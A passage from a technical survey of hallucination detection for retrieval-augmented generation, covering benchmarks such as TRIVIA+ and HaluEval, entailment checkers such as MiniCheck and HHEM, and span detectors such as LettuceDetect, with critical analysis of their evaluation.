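FaithBench contains organic errors from a newer and wider range of generators (ten models from eight families), labelled by human experts. Its builders deliberately chose summaries on which existing detectors disagreed. The best detector had a balanced accuracy of only 62%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty summaries that a detector flags and the share of clean ones that it passes, and chance is 50%. Much of that poor result is due to the selection, which leaves out the easy cases on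 which detectors agree. FaithBench can show which detectors cope best with hard cases, but not how often a detector errs in ordinary use.

### TRIVIA+

Chen and colleagues reviewed 23 hallucination benchmarks and found none with all seven properties that they wanted. They built TRIVIA+, published at the ACL conference in July 2026, to have them all:

- errors that models made unprompted
- test labels that people have verified
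- long contexts, which are common in RAG systems
- training labels with realistic mistakes, since few teams can afford clean ones
- both contradictions and unsupported additions
- responses from several models
- several subject areas

The questions come from five existing collections. These include web searches, questions about medical papers on COVID-19, and DROP, a set of paragraphs with questions that need steps such as counting or arithmetic. Chen and colleagues first put the questions to a commercial model from 2024, which they could not name for legal reasons. They kept the questions where its answer shared almost no wording with the reference answer, because those answers seemed more likely to contain errors. Two open models, Gemma-7b and Mixtral 8x7b, then answered the same questions.

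This selection raised the number of faulty responses to 1,123 out of 3,224 (35%) without altering any of them, but it means 35% is not a natural error rate. The rate was 18% for the commercial model and over 40% for the other two. It also varied by subject, from 14% for the COVID-19 questions to 50% for DROP.

Eighteen annotators labelled the responses sentence by sentence. For the first third of the data, two people labelled each sample. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, and if there was still no clear majority, another two did. Chen and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate each annotator's error rate, dropped several weak annotators, and had three people label each remaining sample.

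Individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and the extra votes helped to make up for their mistakes. When two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, a majority of three such annotators would be right about 87% of the time if their mistakes were independent. Dropping the weakest annotators should have raised that figure, but some labels are probably still wrong, so even a detector that made no mistakes would score below 100%.

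The contexts vary enough in length to compare detectors on short and long sources. The table gives F1 scores for two detectors. One is an LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to reason before giving a verdict. The other is Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on the dataset's labelled examples.

| Context length | Faulty responses | Judge | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 characters | 40% | 0.71 | 0.73 |
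| 1,000 to 5,000 | 37% | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Over 5,000 | 28% | 0.62 | 0.50 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that all their detectors degrade sharply on long contexts. For the judge, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because long contexts also had fewer faulty responses, and lower prevalence reduces F1 by itself. Over the whole test, the judge had a recall of 0.82 and a precision of 0.60, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.29. If recall and the false-alarm rate stayed at those levels, F1 would fall from about 0.73 when 40% of responses are faulty to about 0.64 when 28% are. The table shows almost exactly this fall, so the judge may have performed about as well on long contexts as on short ones.

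The same calculation for the fine-tuned model predicts a fall of about 0.09, but the actual fall was 0.22. More than half of its decline therefore looks like a real loss of ability. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues left the longest 16% of samples out of its training data.

### Injected errors

Organic errors are expensive to collect because people have to find them. An injected error is one that someone adds on purpose, either by altering a correct response or by telling a model to write a wrong one, so its label is known in advance. Injection also gives the error's exact character positions, so builders of tests for code and tool output still use it. To build HaluEval, a large dataset from 2023, researchers told ChatGPT to write faulty answers, summaries and dialogue turns. Chen and colleagues point out that labels produced by injection can still be wrong, because a model told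 to hallucinate sometimes fails to, and the supposedly clean responses can contain organic errors.

A more serious drawback is that injected errors can be far too easy to detect. The next table compares F1 scores for the same two kinds of detector on three datasets, with the score for flagging everything as a baseline. The RAGTruth baseline is based on a prevalence of about 18% in the test set, inferred from the published scores.

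| Dataset | Errors | Flagging everything | Judge | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, questions | Injected | 0.67 | 0.825 | 0.996 |
| RAGTruth, questions | Organic | 0.30 | 0.617 | 0.671 |
| TRIVIA+ | Organic | 0.52 | 0.694 | 0.663 |

Prevalence explains some of the gap between HaluEval and the others, but not most of it. The fine-tuned model's AUROC, which prevalence does not affect, was 0.999 on HaluEval, 0.87 on RAGTruth and 0.78 on TRIVIA+. HaluEval was also the only dataset on which training gave the model a large advantage over the judge. This suggests the model had learned something peculiar to that dataset. The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is an old model, so its scores on organic errors are a poor guide to what current judges can do, but the contrast between the datasets does not depend on the judge's age.

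In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) trained DeBERTa-v3, a small text classifier, on all three of HaluEval's tasks. They then removed the source from the test examples and ran the same detector again. On the question-answering task, F1 fell only from 0.97 to 0.96, which suggests that the detector had learned to identify hallucinated answers with little help from the source.

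A detector without access to the source cannot check an answer against it, so it must have used clues in the question and the answer. Chundru and Biswas suggest that the wrong answers contain implausible names and numbers. The detector may also have learned to recognise ChatGPT's style, since ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers and the right ones came from an existing question set.

When either clue is available, a near-perfect score on these questions is almost no evidence that a detector can find contextual hallucinations. A detector that relied on plausibility and had learned the bridge's history would wrongly flag a summary that repeated the leaflet's misprinted date of 1980, and wrongly pass one that changed it to 1890 without noting the change.

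HaluEval's summaries are a better test. Without the source, F1 on them fell from 0.96 to 0.73, not far above the 0.67 that flagging everything would score on a balanced set. F1 on dialogue fell only from 0.82 to 0.79. Chundru and Biswas take the overall drop, from 0.91 to 0.82, as confirmation that their detector compares responses with sources, but the results on summaries support that conclusion much better than the results on questions. The test may even underestimate how well a detector could do from the responses alone, because this one was trained with sources and one trained without them might have found more clues.

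The same detector failed on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims paired with evidence from research abstracts. Its F1 was 0.52 and its accuracy was 35%, the same scores it would get by flagging all 106 test claims. The change of subject may explain this failure just as well as the artificial training errors.

Anyone who builds a dataset from injected errors can easily run the same check by testing a detector without the source. If the detector does nearly as well as it does with the source, the dataset does not test whether the source supports the text.

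### When a model writes the labels

Human labelling is slow and expensive, so some datasets use labels from a model instead. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such dataset, PsiloQA, which covers 14 languages. GPT-4o wrote questions and reference answers from Wikipedia passages. Various other models then answered the questions without seeing the passages, and GPT-4o marked the words in each answer that conflicted with the passage or the reference answer. This produced about 70,000 labelled answers, and the labelling cost an estimated $535. Rykov and colleagues estimate that human labels for the question-answering part of RAGTruth alone cost about $3,000.

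The errors in PsiloQA arose naturally, when models answered questions from memory without a source. The dataset therefore has no examples of a generator confusing two passages or overstating what a document says. It can still be used to test whether a detector finds words that a passage does not support, including in languages that most other datasets lack. Nearly four in five training examples contain an error, a far higher rate than most real systems would produce.

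Three people checked GPT-4o's labels on 100 English examples. Their combined markings had an IoU of 71% with GPT-4o's, while pairs of people averaged 77% with each other. That is reasonable agreement, but Rykov and colleagues did not repeat the check in the other 13 languages. The best detector they trained on PsiloQA also reached an IoU of 71% in English, so it matched GPT-4o's labels about as well as people did. A higher score might mean only that a detector imitates GPT-4o more closely.

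*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) brings together 17 datasets and 16 detectors to compare the detectors under identical conditions. Li and colleagues generated new responses with the same few models and used AUROC as the main measure. GPT-4o-mini labelled each response as correct, a hallucination or an abstention, mostly by comparing it with reference answers, and Li and colleagues excluded the abstentions.

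OpenHalDet compares detectors more fairly by testing them under standard conditions, but much of it measures whether an answer is correct, not whether a source supports it. Its datasets include mathematics, programming and general-knowledge questions, where a wrong answer counts as a hallucination even though there is no source to contradict. It also includes RAGTruth and a news summarisation dataset, and results on these two are more relevant to contextual hallucination than the overall average.

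Chen and colleagues measured how much labels produced by a model can distort a detector's score. They replaced the human test labels in TRIVIA+ with the verdicts of a prompted judge, which matched the human labels only 75% of the time. They then tested a second judge with the same prompt plus three examples. Its F1 was 0.929 against the first judge's labels and 0.692 against the human labels. The first figure was higher because the second judge repeated many of the first judge's mistakes, and these were counted as correct.

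Detectors that worked differently gained less. SelfCheckGPT, which compares a response with other answers sampled from a model, scored 0.763 instead of 0.675, and the fine-tuned model scored 0.708 instead of 0.663. By contrast, when Chen and colleagues flipped 15% of the human labels at random, the second judge's measured F1 fell to 0.613.

To tell whether a score is too high or too low, we therefore need to know both how many labels are wrong and whether the detector tends to make the same mistakes as the labeller. On OpenHalDet, for example, a judge built on GPT-4o-mini would have an unfair advantage over one built on an unrelated model.

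## Checking claims by textual entailment

Many detectors test whether a source supports a claim by checking for textual entailment. One text entails another if someone who read the first would conclude that the second is true. An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. When the first text is a source and the second is a claim from a response, these outcomes mean that the source supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither, in which case the claim is an unsupported addition.

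Researchers trained early entailment models mostly on pairs of single sentences. But a source can run to many pages, and a response usually makes several claims, so detectors divide the work into steps.

### The steps

Yu and colleagues illustrate the steps with the rules for a free trial, shortened here. The source has four sentences:

1. Only the free trial can get an extension, not the paid plans.
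2. Only new users qualify, and they must verify their identity first.
3. The free trial lasts 14 days.
4. Users who qualify can request one extension of seven days.

The response reads, "Verification is not required. The free trial lasts 14 days, and verified new users can extend it once by seven days. It also includes priority email support."

The detector first splits the response into claims. The second sentence states two facts, so splitting by sentence gives three claims and splitting into atomic facts gives four. The detector then rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, replacing "it" with "the free trial". Next it selects evidence. Yu and colleagues slide a window along the source. A two-sentence window that moves one sentence at a time gives three overlapping chunks. Other systems search for the passages that best match each claim. An entailment model, or a language model prompted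 to do the same, then judges every claim against every chunk.

| Claim | Sentences 1–2 | Sentences 2–3 | Sentences 3–4 | Whole source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification is not required | Contradicted | Contradicted | No evidence | Contradicted |
| The free trial lasts 14 days | No evidence | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Verified new users can extend the free trial once by seven days | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Supported |
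| The free trial includes priority email support | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

The last step combines the chunk verdicts into a verdict on each claim, and then the claim verdicts into a verdict on the response. Under Yu and colleagues' rules, a claim fails if any chunk contradicts it, and otherwise passes if any chunk supports it. The response fails if any claim does. The claim about the extension would fail on the chunks alone, because it depends on sentences 1, 2 and 4, which never appear in the same chunk. Yu and colleagues therefore check each claim again against the whole source, and that second verdict is final.

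### History: from sentence pairs to atomic facts

Early attempts to run entailment models on whole documents did little better than guessing. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, traced the problem to the length of the texts. In their example, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that a document entailed a three-sentence summary, although the third sentence had no support. They then scored every document sentence against every summary sentence:

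| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest score | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of SummaC averages the highest score in each column, which gives 0.67. The sentence that scored 0.04 is the one at fault. A second version replaces the maximum with a small trained layer that uses all the scores in a column. This raised balanced accuracy over six datasets from 72.1% to 74.4%.

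Splitting texts into sentences helped weak entailment models most. The simpler version scored 56.4% on whole texts and 70.3% on sentence pairs when it used a model trained on one standard dataset. It scored 72.1% on both when it used a model trained on more varied data.

The main alternative at the time was question answering. A system such as FEQA writes questions about the summary, answers them from the document and compares those answers with the summary. QuestEval, the best of these systems in Laban and colleagues' tests, reached 69.4%, but it processed only 23 documents a minute, compared with more than 430 for SummaC.

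AlignScore (Zha et al., 2023) combines scores as SummaC does, but it uses larger pieces of evidence and was trained on far more data. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), that data came from seven tasks, including entailment, paraphrase and question answering. AlignScore compares each sentence of the response with chunks of evidence about 350 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, keeps the best score for each sentence and averages those scores.

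*FActScore* (Min et al., 2023) splits responses more finely, into atomic facts, and scores each response by the share of those facts that a chosen knowledge source supports. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind this score: nobody could dispute whether a fact has support, all facts matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. The borderline cases described earlier violate the first assumption. Under the second, a wrong middle name lowers a biography's score as much as a wrong cause of death.

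### MiniCheck

Checking atomic facts one at a time takes a lot of computation. A biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 of them, so comparing each with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) therefore trained small models to check a whole sentence at once without overlooking any of its facts.

One of their examples shows why this is difficult. A summary says that airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, but that experts disagree. In the source, the expert accepts the excuse about weather and rejects only the one about labour. The summary sentence is mostly right, so a checker has to notice that "disagree" wrongly applies to weather as well as labour.

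To teach this, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 produce training examples in two ways:

- **From a claim to a document.** GPT-4 wrote two sentences for each fact in a claim, so that only the pair together supported the fact, and then a document containing all the pairs. Leaving out one sentence gave a very similar document that no longer supported the claim.
- **From a document to a claim.** GPT-4 summarised part of a real document. The researchers then deleted one sentence of that part at a time, and GPT-4 judged which facts in the summary still had support.

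This gave about 14,000 examples, and the researchers added 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset. They checked a sample of 80 new examples and found that only about 80% of the labels were correct, but without the new examples, the best model's balanced accuracy fell from 74.7% to 59.9%.

That model has 770 million parameters. It estimates the probability that a document supports a sentence and, by default, treats a probability above 0.5 as support. It does not distinguish contradictions from additions, give reasons or mark the unsupported words. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten human-labelled datasets, it scored nearly as high as the GPT-4 of the time, which scored 75.3%. Checking all 13,000 test examples cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4.

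A newer version has seven billion parameters. According to Bespoke Labs' *Llama-3.1-Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B*, it was trained on 35,000 examples, accepts up to 32,000 tokens of source text and checks more than 500 documents a minute on one graphics card. It still takes claims one sentence at a time. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* reports that it scored 77.4% on an expanded LLM-AggreFact, which put it ahead of much larger models of its day, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

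### HHEM

HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, gives one score for a whole response. Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, trained the first version on entailment data and then on the FEVER, Vitamin C and PAWS datasets. The source and the response together had to fit into 512 tokens. Scores run from 0 for a hallucination to 1 for full consistency, and 0.5 is the usual threshold. Vectara's public leaderboard, which ranks generators by how often they hallucinate in summaries, uses a commercial version of HHEM with the same threshold.

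Version 2 of HHEM removed the length limit. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* gives the example of a summary that named a director and two writers for the film *Boyhood*, although the source mentioned none of them. The first version scored the summary 0.98, and version 2.1 scored it 0.26. The open release, HHEM-2.1-Open, has about 110 million parameters and can check 2,000 tokens on a desktop processor in under 1.5 seconds.

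The open release misses many errors. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compares it with the company's commercial model, HHEM-2.3. The open model found at most 38% of the faulty summaries in any length group of RAGTruth, while HHEM-2.3 found at least 76%. Vectara sells HHEM-2.3, so it has an interest in this result. The comparison gives mixed evidence that the open model performs badly on long sources. Its balanced accuracy was nine points lower on long media interviews than on short ones, but 15 points higher on long meetings than on short ones.

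Yu and colleagues tested Vectara's commercial service on their corrected labels. It had a recall of 0.61 and a precision of 0.89 on RAGTruth-Enhance, and a recall of 0.27 and a precision of 1.00 on RAGTruth++. Recall was probably lower than in Vectara's test because the corrected labels include more of the subtle errors.

### Standing in recent tests

*From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026) compares the models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 for faulty responses and the F1 for clean ones. Across several benchmarks, including RAGTruth and HaluEval, a 110-million-parameter HHEM averaged 57.6%, the 2024 MiniCheck 62.3%, and the larger MiniCheck 68.5%.

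In *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, Bouke (2026) provides the most direct comparison with a language-model judge, running every detector on the same sentences. The table gives AUROC for separating unsupported sentences from supported ones.

| Detector | RAGTruth | Meeting summaries | Short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General entailment model | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
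| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Judge with 14 billion parameters | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

On RAGTruth, the judge scored 0.022 higher than MiniCheck but used about 28 times as much computation per sentence. Its lead was much larger on meeting summaries. Since this judge is small by current standards, the claim that MiniCheck matches the best language models no longer holds, but MiniCheck is still a first check that takes little computation.

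### Faults at each step

The rules for the free trial can also show how each step goes wrong.

Splitting can change what a claim says. If the source requires verification and the splitter drops "not" from "Verification is not required", the resulting claim is true and the detector misses the error. If it shortens "Verified new users can extend the free trial" to "Users can extend the free trial", the source contradicts the new claim, and the detector flags a correct response.

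Rewriting a sentence can replace a pronoun with the wrong noun. In *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) link each pronoun to the most recently named entity. Given "The free trial can be extended, unlike a paid plan. It lasts 14 days", that rule rewrites the second sentence as "A paid plan lasts 14 days", which the source does not support.

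Tang and colleagues found little benefit from rewriting sentences to make sense on their own, even when GPT-4 did it. GPT-4 changed between 11% and 57% of the sentences, depending on the dataset, but no detector they tested became more accurate, and MiniCheck's accuracy fell by 0.6 points. They suggest that models can often infer what a pronoun refers to when the source and the sentence share a subject. This may not work in a search engine, so they still recommend rewriting claims before searching for evidence.

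**Evidence selection can miss the decisive sentence.** Suppose the rules end with a fifth sentence, "The company stopped offering extensions in June," and a response says that new users can request an extension. Sentence 4 matches that claim best, so a detector that retrieves only the best match will accept it. A detector that checks every sentence separately but keeps only the highest entailment score, as SummaC's simpler version does, will make the same mistake. Yu and colleagues avoid this by giving contradictions priority, but they then need the second check to catch apparent contradictions that another part of the source resolves.

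Trained checkers generally work better with larger pieces of evidence. In Bouke's test on RAGTruth, reading the full context instead of separate chunks raised MiniCheck's AUROC from 0.792 to 0.831 and AlignScore's from 0.765 to 0.791. Yu and colleagues raised F1 from 0.78 to 0.83 by widening the window from 15 sentences to 25, with an overlap of five. Evidence spread over many retrieved passages causes further problems, which a later section covers.

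Splitting can also remove the connection between two facts. A response might say, "Users must verify their identity because only new users qualify," when the source supports both halves but gives no reason for the verification. Both halves pass, and the detector never checks the causal link between them. A detector can avoid this by keeping the causal statement as an extra claim or by checking the whole sentence. But checking whole sentences brings back the airline problem, where the detector can miss one unsupported fact among supported ones.

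### Combining the verdicts

If a detector flags a response whenever one claim fails, false alarms accumulate. Suppose a response makes 20 claims, all supported, and the detector wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims. If these mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33

so the detector flags a third of all fully supported responses of this length. With five claims the figure is 10%, and with 40 it is 55%. To keep it to 5% for 20 claims, the detector could wrongly reject only about one supported claim in 390. Real mistakes often cluster, for instance when one oddly worded passage causes several false alarms in the same response. Clustering lowers the share of responses flagged, but never below 2% in this example.

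Averaging has the opposite fault of hiding a single low score. If 19 claims score 0.98 and the twentieth scores 0.04, the mean is 0.93, and the response passes at any ordinary threshold.

Taking the best score over all the evidence creates a similar problem for long sources, because an unsupported claim passes if any one chunk matches it by accident. With 50 chunks and a 1% chance of a false match in each, again assuming independence, the claim passes about 40% of the time. Under these rules, long responses tend to produce more false alarms and long sources more misses.

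### Whole responses compared with segments

Measured comparisons mostly favour checking smaller units, though this produces some false alarms. In *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025) ran HHEM on HaluEval's summaries, first whole and then in segments with evidence retrieved for each. The share of faulty summaries it caught rose from 32.2% to 54.4%, while the share of clean summaries it passed fell from 79.4% to 69.0%. Accuracy rose from 55.8% to 61.7%. Some of the gain may come from the retrieval, which took about eight hours, compared with ten minutes for scoring. On short answers, the same procedure lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 73.7%.

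Bouke's experiment isolates the effect of the rule for combining sentence scores into a response score. Each sentence score measures how much less probable the sentence becomes when the source is removed, not whether the source entails it. On RAGTruth, rating each response by its worst sentence gave an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.736 for rating it by the average of its sentences. On meeting summaries, the two figures were 0.697 and 0.608. The difference was not significant for short answers, or on RAGTruth when smaller models did the scoring.

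Yu and colleagues compared their claim-by-claim method with a single prompt to the same model, GPT-4o mini. On RAGTruth++, answer-level F1 was 0.776 for the full method and 0.727 for the single prompt. Span-F1 differed far more, at 0.404 against 0.081, so checking claims separately helped mainly to locate the errors.

Checking claims smaller than a sentence seems to add little. When Tang and colleagues split sentences into atomic facts, GPT-4 gained 0.3 points, AlignScore gained 1.1 and MiniCheck lost 1.4, while the cost rose two to four times. A capable judge also doesn't need a separate call for every sentence. GPT-4 was about equally accurate when given a whole summary in one call and asked for a verdict on each sentence, and the cost fell from $16.70 to $6.72. This is the sensible default for a judge of that kind.

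## Marking the unsupported words in a response

Span detectors mark the unsupported words in a response, whereas a verdict on each sentence leaves an editor to work out which words to change. Most span detectors are encoders, models that read a text all at once and produce a list of numbers for each token, based on what comes before and after it. Encoders do not generate text, so they can be much smaller and faster than a language-model judge.

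LettuceDetect has a simple design that several later detectors copy. Kovács and Recski (2025) built it on ModernBERT, a mainly English encoder that can read 8,192 tokens. The base version has 150 million parameters and the large version has 396 million.

### From tokens to spans

The encoder takes the context, the question and the response as input, in that order, with a separator between them. Each encoder layer updates every token's vector using the rest of the input, so the vector for "1964" in the response can reflect the "1890" in the context. A final layer converts the vector for each response token *i* into a probability *pᵢ* that the context does not support that token.

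Kovács and Recski trained the model on RAGTruth. A response token has the label *yᵢ* = 1 if it lies inside a span that an annotator marked, and 0 otherwise. Training reduces the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, averaged over the set *R* of response tokens:

loss = −(1/|R|) × Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)], summed over i in R

Tokens in the context and the question affect every *pᵢ*, but they have no labels and add nothing to the loss, so the model is not trained to assess the source itself.

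*Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar detector had the best F1 when supported and unsupported tokens were weighted equally. Giving unsupported tokens extra weight to make up for their rarity led the detector to mark many supported words as unsupported.

LettuceDetect marks every response token whose probability of being unsupported is above 0.5, then joins neighbouring marked tokens into one span. The table below applies this method to the faulty answer about the Forth Bridge, using invented probabilities, at a threshold of 0.5 and at a lower one.

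| Word or words | Probability | Marked at 0.5 | Marked at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Forth Bridge | 0.03 or less | No | No |
| a | 0.34 | No | Yes |
| World | 0.71 | Yes | Yes |
| Heritage | 0.83 | Yes | Yes |
| Site | 0.62 | Yes | Yes |
| opened | 0.08 | No | No |
| in | 0.31 | No | Yes |
| 1964 | 0.46 | No | Yes |
| and carries the railway between Edinburgh and | 0.06 or less | No | No |
| Fife | 0.33 | No | Yes |

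At a threshold of 0.5, the detector marks "World Heritage Site" and misses the wrong year. At 0.3, it marks "a World Heritage Site", "in 1964" and "Fife", finding both errors but also flagging a correct place name. If annotators marked "a World Heritage Site" and "1964", the span-F1 is 0.86 at the higher threshold and 0.88 at the lower one. The scores barely differ, although only the output at the lower threshold would lead an editor to correct the year.

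A low score in the middle of a phrase can also split the marked text. If "Heritage" had scored 0.45, the higher threshold would have left two fragments, "World" and "Site". *CORTEX*, whose detector uses a language model's internal signals, adds a smoothing step to avoid such splits, since errors tend to span neighbouring words.

Kovács and Recski trained LettuceDetect only on whether annotators had marked a token, leaving out RAGTruth's error types, so it cannot distinguish phrases that the source contradicts from phrases that the source doesn't mention.

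### Why summaries are harder

On RAGTruth's original labels, the large version had these scores, in per cent:

| Task | Span precision | Span recall | Span-F1 | Answer-level F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 66.9 | 62.1 | 64.4 | 70.2 |
| Business descriptions | 64.7 | 56.0 | 60.0 | 88.5 |
| Summaries | 60.2 | 35.5 | 44.6 | 59.7 |
| All | 64.9 | 54.0 | 58.9 | 79.2 |

The answer-level score for business descriptions is high largely because nearly two-thirds of the descriptions in the test set contain an error. The detector does worst on summaries, mostly because its recall is low. It finds about a third of the characters that annotators marked.

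Kovács and Recski do not explain the gap between summaries and answers to questions. The published recall figures imply that about 23% of the test summaries contain an error, compared with 18% of the answers. This difference in prevalence cannot account for the gap, because it would produce one in the opposite direction.

The amount of rewording is a more likely cause. An answer often follows one retrieved passage closely, while a sentence in a summary may combine facts from several paragraphs in new words. The encoder then has to detect the one word that changes the meaning of a fluent sentence. Training data may also contribute. More than half of RAGTruth's faulty responses are business descriptions, and training on errors in a restaurant description may not help a model much in detecting errors about news.

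Some evidence suggests that the encoder is the main limit. Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIN*, a toolkit for running and comparing detectors, trained several models to judge whole responses from RAGTruth. ModernBERT-large had an AUROC of 0.80 on questions and 0.62 on summaries, while Qwen3-4B, a language model with about ten times as many parameters, had 0.94 and 0.92. Too few examples or bad labels should have hurt both models. However, the comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because this ModernBERT-large had an F1 of only 28% on summaries, less than half of LettuceDetect's with the same encoder.

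### Asking a model to quote the words

A generative model can also mark unsupported spans by quoting them. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) give the model the request, the context and the response, and ask it to list the unsupported phrases, copied exactly from the response, with an error type for each. Software then searches the response for each phrase and records where it starts and ends. This way the model doesn't have to count characters, which language models do badly.

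An exact search fails if the model misquotes the response. The model might write "UNESCO World Heritage Site" when the response has only "World Heritage Site", or correct a spelling mistake as it copies. The software then loses an error that the model had detected. A looser search may recover it, or may match the wrong words. Kovács and colleagues saw judges produce inexact quotations when the response was an instruction for editing code.

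A quoted phrase can also occur more than once in the response. In "The Forth Road Bridge opened in 1964. The Forth Bridge also opened in 1964", only the second year is wrong. If the model quotes just "1964" to flag it, software that marks the first match will mark the correct year, and marking every match will mark both. A longer quotation such as "also opened in 1964" would identify the second year, but it would include correct words. When Kovács and colleagues injected errors to build their training data, they discarded any edit whose original wording did not occur exactly once, but a detector in use cannot discard ambiguous cases.

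Small models may be unable to do the task without training. In Parchiev and colleagues' test on the English part of PsiloQA, Qwen3-4B had a span-F1 of 0% without training and 75% with it. A trained ModernBERT-large reached 73%, and GPT-5.4-mini reached 72% without training. The last three scores overstate how well these three models do. The untrained Qwen3-4B's results imply that about half of the characters in the test are unsupported, so marking every character would give a span-F1 of about 68%. IoU separates the three models better, at 69% for the trained Qwen3-4B, 64% for ModernBERT-large and 60% for GPT-5.4-mini.

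Kovács and colleagues trained an encoder and a generative detector on the same data. On RAGTruth, the 307-million-parameter encoder had a span-F1 of 52.8%, and the two-billion-parameter generative detector had 57.4%. Some of that difference may come from model size. Both scored lower than LettuceDetect-large, which had 58.9%.

Claim checkers can also mark spans by tracing a failed claim back to the words it came from. Yu and colleagues' detector does this, often marking most of a sentence. On RAGTruth-Enhance it found 59% of the unsupported characters, twice as many as LettuceDetect, but its precision was 40%, compared with 73% for LettuceDetect.

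### Reading longer sources

An encoder has to fit the source and the response into its input together. *Luna* (Belyi, Friel and colleagues, 2024) addressed this constraint before long-input encoders were common. Luna, a commercial detector from Galileo Technologies, is built on an entailment model with 440 million parameters. It splits the source into parts and processes each part with the full question and response in a 512-token window. For each response token, it estimates the probability that the source text in each window supports it.

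Suppose one window contains the opening year of the Forth Bridge and another contains what it carries. A detector that gave each window a single verdict on "The Forth Bridge opened in 1890 and carries the railway" would reject the sentence both times. Luna keeps the highest support that each token receives in any window, so "1890" passes on the first window and "railway" on the second. The score for the whole response is the support of its weakest token:

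probability of hallucination = 1 − min over tokens (max over windows of support)

This rule has a weakness that Belyi and colleagues do not discuss. If the year of the road bridge is in a window of its own, "1964" may look well supported there, and the rule could then accept it for the railway bridge.

Scoring each token seems to help with long documents. On legal contracts of more than 16,000 tokens, Luna performed 32% worse than on short ones, while a version trained to give one verdict per response performed 44% worse. But Luna's marks are less precise than its token-level design suggests, because GPT-4-turbo labelled the training data sentence by sentence, and every token in a partly unsupported sentence counted as unsupported.

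Luna's answer-level F1 on RAGTruth was 65.4%, well below LettuceDetect-large's, but Luna had not been trained on that dataset. Verdha (2025) made a fairer comparison in *Multilingual Hallucination Detection for RAG Applications* by retraining LettuceDetect on Luna's data. The retrained model's overall AUROC on that data was 0.84, against 0.80 for Luna, but Luna scored higher on finance, medicine and general knowledge.

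Newer encoders read more text in one pass. Liu and colleagues extended one encoder's input limit to 32,000 tokens and tested it on 337 responses about stories, articles and government reports. The inputs averaged 17,500 tokens, and half of the responses contained injected errors. The extended encoder had a recall of 0.55, compared with 0.06 for a model that cut off the input at about 8,000 tokens.

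Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to evidence that the shorter model never saw. That explanation fits the result poorly, because missing evidence should make a detector flag too much, not too little. The response comes last in the input, so truncation may also have removed part of it. The extended encoder can read 32,000 tokens, but in a separate test it reliably used evidence only up to about 2,000 tokens away and struggled beyond 4,000. Its answer-level F1 on RAGTruth's short sources was 77.0%, slightly below that of LettuceDetect-large.

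| Detector | Size | Input limit | Speed on one graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 440 million parameters | 512 tokens per window | 16,000 tokens in under a second |
| LettuceDetect | 150 or 396 million | 4,096 tokens as trained | 30 to 60 responses a second |
| Liu and colleagues' encoder | 22 layers | 32,000 tokens | 62 inputs a second at 512 tokens, 15 at 24,000 |
| Kovács and colleagues' encoder | 307 million | 8,192 tokens | Not reported |

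Liu and colleagues' encoder can also stop after 16 of its 22 layers, which makes it about 1.4 times as fast but lowers its answer-level F1 on validation data from 95.5% to 92.8%.

### Other languages

One way researchers have extended span detection beyond English is by translating a labelled English dataset. Verdha put tags around each unsupported span in RAGTruth and had a language model translate the text into German with the tags in place. A 610-million-parameter detector trained on the translation had an answer-level F1 of 75.0% and a span-F1 of 50.0%. On summaries, its span-F1 was 21.2%, and it found 14% of the marked characters.

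The translated test set may make the detector look better than it is. Verdha checked 100 of the translated business descriptions and found untranslated field names or values in all of them. After she corrected these faults, the detector's span-F1 on those descriptions fell from 59.0% to 42.7%. She attributes the drop to the model having adapted to the same faults in its training data.

According to *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026), LettuceDetect now supports seven languages, and the paper adds detectors for Danish and Icelandic. *Turk-LettuceDetect* (2025) applies the same design to Turkish.

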